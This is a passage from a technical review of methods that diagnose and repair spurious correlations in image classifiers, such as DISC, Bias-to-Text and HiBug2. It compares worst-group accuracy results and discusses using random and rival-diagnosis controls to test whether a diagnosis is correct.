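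DISC first divides the training images into clusters. For each cluster j, it calculates the gradient M_j of the loss with respect to the weights of the network's last layer. The product v_i · M_j shows how strongly training on that cluster would tie concept i to a class. The concept's sensitivity is the variance of this value across the clusters:

S_i = Var_j(v_i · M_j).

Every cluster of cat photographs shows the shape of a cat, but only some show beds, so a high variance across clusters suggests that a concept is spurious. However, a relevant concept such as webbed feet could also have a high variance, because it may be visible in only some photographs.

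If the network associates beds with cats, DISC blends pictures of beds into photographs of dogs. Each new image is λX + (1 − λ)X_bed, where X is the dog photograph and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The label remains "dog". DISC recalculates the sensitivities throughout training because a network can learn new shortcuts as it loses old ones.

DISC raised worst-group accuracy from 62.1% to 73.5% on MetaShift and from 63.7% to 88.7% on Waterbirds. But on Waterbirds, Wu and colleagues also gave extra weight to the rare groups. A baseline that used only such weighting reached 76.2%, so about half of the gain may come from the weighting rather than the concepts.

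### Repairs guided by words

Bias-to-Text turns its keywords into group labels for training. CLIP compares each training image with sentences such as "a photo of a bird in the forest" and assigns it to the closest group. The classifier then trains with group DRO, a method by Sagawa and colleagues that minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ),

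where θ stands for the classifier's weights and L_g is the average loss in group g. Kim and colleagues report these worst-group accuracies:

| Training | CelebA (blond hair) | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.7% | 62.6% |
| CNC, which infers groups without words | 88.8% | 88.5% |
| Group DRO with keyword groups | 90.4% | 90.7% |
| Group DRO with true groups | 90.0% | 89.9% |

The keywords worked as well as the true group labels. Average accuracy fell from 94.9% to 93.2% on CelebA and from 97.3% to 92.1% on Waterbirds.

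For this repair, the keywords must sort images into the right groups, but they do not have to name the cause of the errors. The mistaken keyword "seagull", for example, might still pick out landbirds on water. CNC came within about two percentage points of this repair without using any words, so most of the improvement does not depend on a verbal diagnosis.

HiBug2 uses its diagnosis to choose new training data. It ranks combinations of tags by the model's accuracy on them, then searches a pool of images for those that match the worst combinations. Chen and colleagues report overall scores for this repair, not worst-group accuracy. They also tried to fix a single error slice by training a bear classifier further on 20 images of white, sitting teddy bears. Its accuracy on such bears rose from 50.0% to 87.5%.

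Accuracy also rose from 84.0% to 86.2% on error slices that shared one of the two tags, but it fell from 82.9% to 79.1% on data that shared neither. Chen and colleagues attribute the fall to overfitting, but the classifier may simply have become more likely to predict "teddy bear". Training on 20 other images of teddy bears would have shown how much of the gain came from using white, sitting ones.

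### Repairs that ignore the diagnosis

Adding randomly chosen training data often improves a classifier. A repair is therefore evidence for a diagnosis only if it works better than a repair that uses the same amount of data with no diagnosis or a rival diagnosis. Chen and colleagues tested this by comparing the effect of adding images chosen by HiBug2 with that of adding the same number of random images. Wu and colleagues ran a similar comparison by blending in randomly chosen concepts.

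| Test | Before | Guided repair | Random repair | Share of the gain from the random repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiBug2, types of bear | 78.0% | 83.9% | 81.7% | 63% |
| HiBug2, human poses | 82.2% | 83.9% | 82.9% | 41% |
| HiBug2, object detection | 65.1% | 68.3% | 65.5% | 13% |
| DISC, MetaShift | 62.1% | 72.6% | 64.5% | 23% |
| DISC, Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.7% | 85.9% | 89% |
| DISC, satellite photographs | 32.3% | 36.1% | 32.1% | None |

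The HiBug2 rows give overall scores and the DISC rows give worst-group accuracy. DISC's result for MetaShift is slightly lower here than in the main experiment. The guided repair did better in every comparison, but its advantage varied greatly. On Waterbirds, DISC improved accuracy by 25 points, but random concepts achieved 22 of those points, so most of the improvement is not evidence for DISC's diagnosis.

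The random concepts for Waterbirds were partly informed, though. Wu and colleagues chose them only from colours, textures and nature, so about a third were things like "forest" and "lake". Drawing concepts from all six categories, including household objects, would have been a stricter control.

Chen and colleagues also compared HiBug2's diagnosis with one from its predecessor, HiBug. On the bears, HiBug reached 83.2%, 0.7 points less than HiBug2. Both diagnoses were useful, and the small difference is weak evidence about which one explains the errors better.

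In another test, Wu and colleagues deleted "bamboo" and "forest" from the concept bank. DISC then attributed the errors to "canopy", "ground" and "plant", but its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell by only 0.9 points. The repair can therefore be robust to missing concepts, but its success does not confirm that the diagnosis named the right ones, since related concepts can work nearly as well.

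Three other studies included relevant comparisons:

- *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* removed background features from a CLIP model, which raised its accuracy on waterbirds on land from 48% to about 71%. As a control, the study removed an equal number of randomly chosen active features, to check that the gain came from choosing the right ones.
- Zhang et al. retrained the last layer of a classifier using error slices from their own method, GH-ESD, and from two rivals, Domino and FACTS. The slices from GH-ESD led to similar or better worst-group accuracy.
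- Kim and colleagues added keywords to the sentences that CLIP uses to classify birds. Keywords linked to the errors raised worst-group accuracy from 50.3% to 61.7%, while keywords without such a link lowered it to 45.4%.

In the CBDebug study, CBDebug made better use of the students' marks than other ways of retraining did. The study did not test randomly marked concepts, however, so it is unclear how much the marks themselves matter. Pairs of students agreed on only about half of the concepts in the post-hoc models, yet the repair still helped on average. With PIP-Net, Learning from Failure, a method by Nam and colleagues that uses no marks, achieved about half of CBDebug's gain on Waterbirds and almost three quarters on MetaShift.

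A repair can work better than adding random data even when the diagnosis is wrong. Suppose again that a classifier mislabels waterbirds in dark images, and that forest images are usually dark. A developer who thinks the forest causes the errors adds 100 photographs of waterbirds in forests. Most of them are dark, so they help more than 100 random photographs of waterbirds would, and the developer wrongly concludes that the forest was the cause.

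Testing the rival diagnosis too would reveal the mistake. The developer could train one copy of the classifier on extra photographs of waterbirds in bright forests and another on the same number of photographs of waterbirds on dark lakes. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that a diagnosis used for debugging needs predictable effects and clear criteria for failure, so the developer should write down the expected results before training. If darkness is the cause, the dark lake photographs should reduce the errors in dark forests too, while the bright forest photographs should make little difference.
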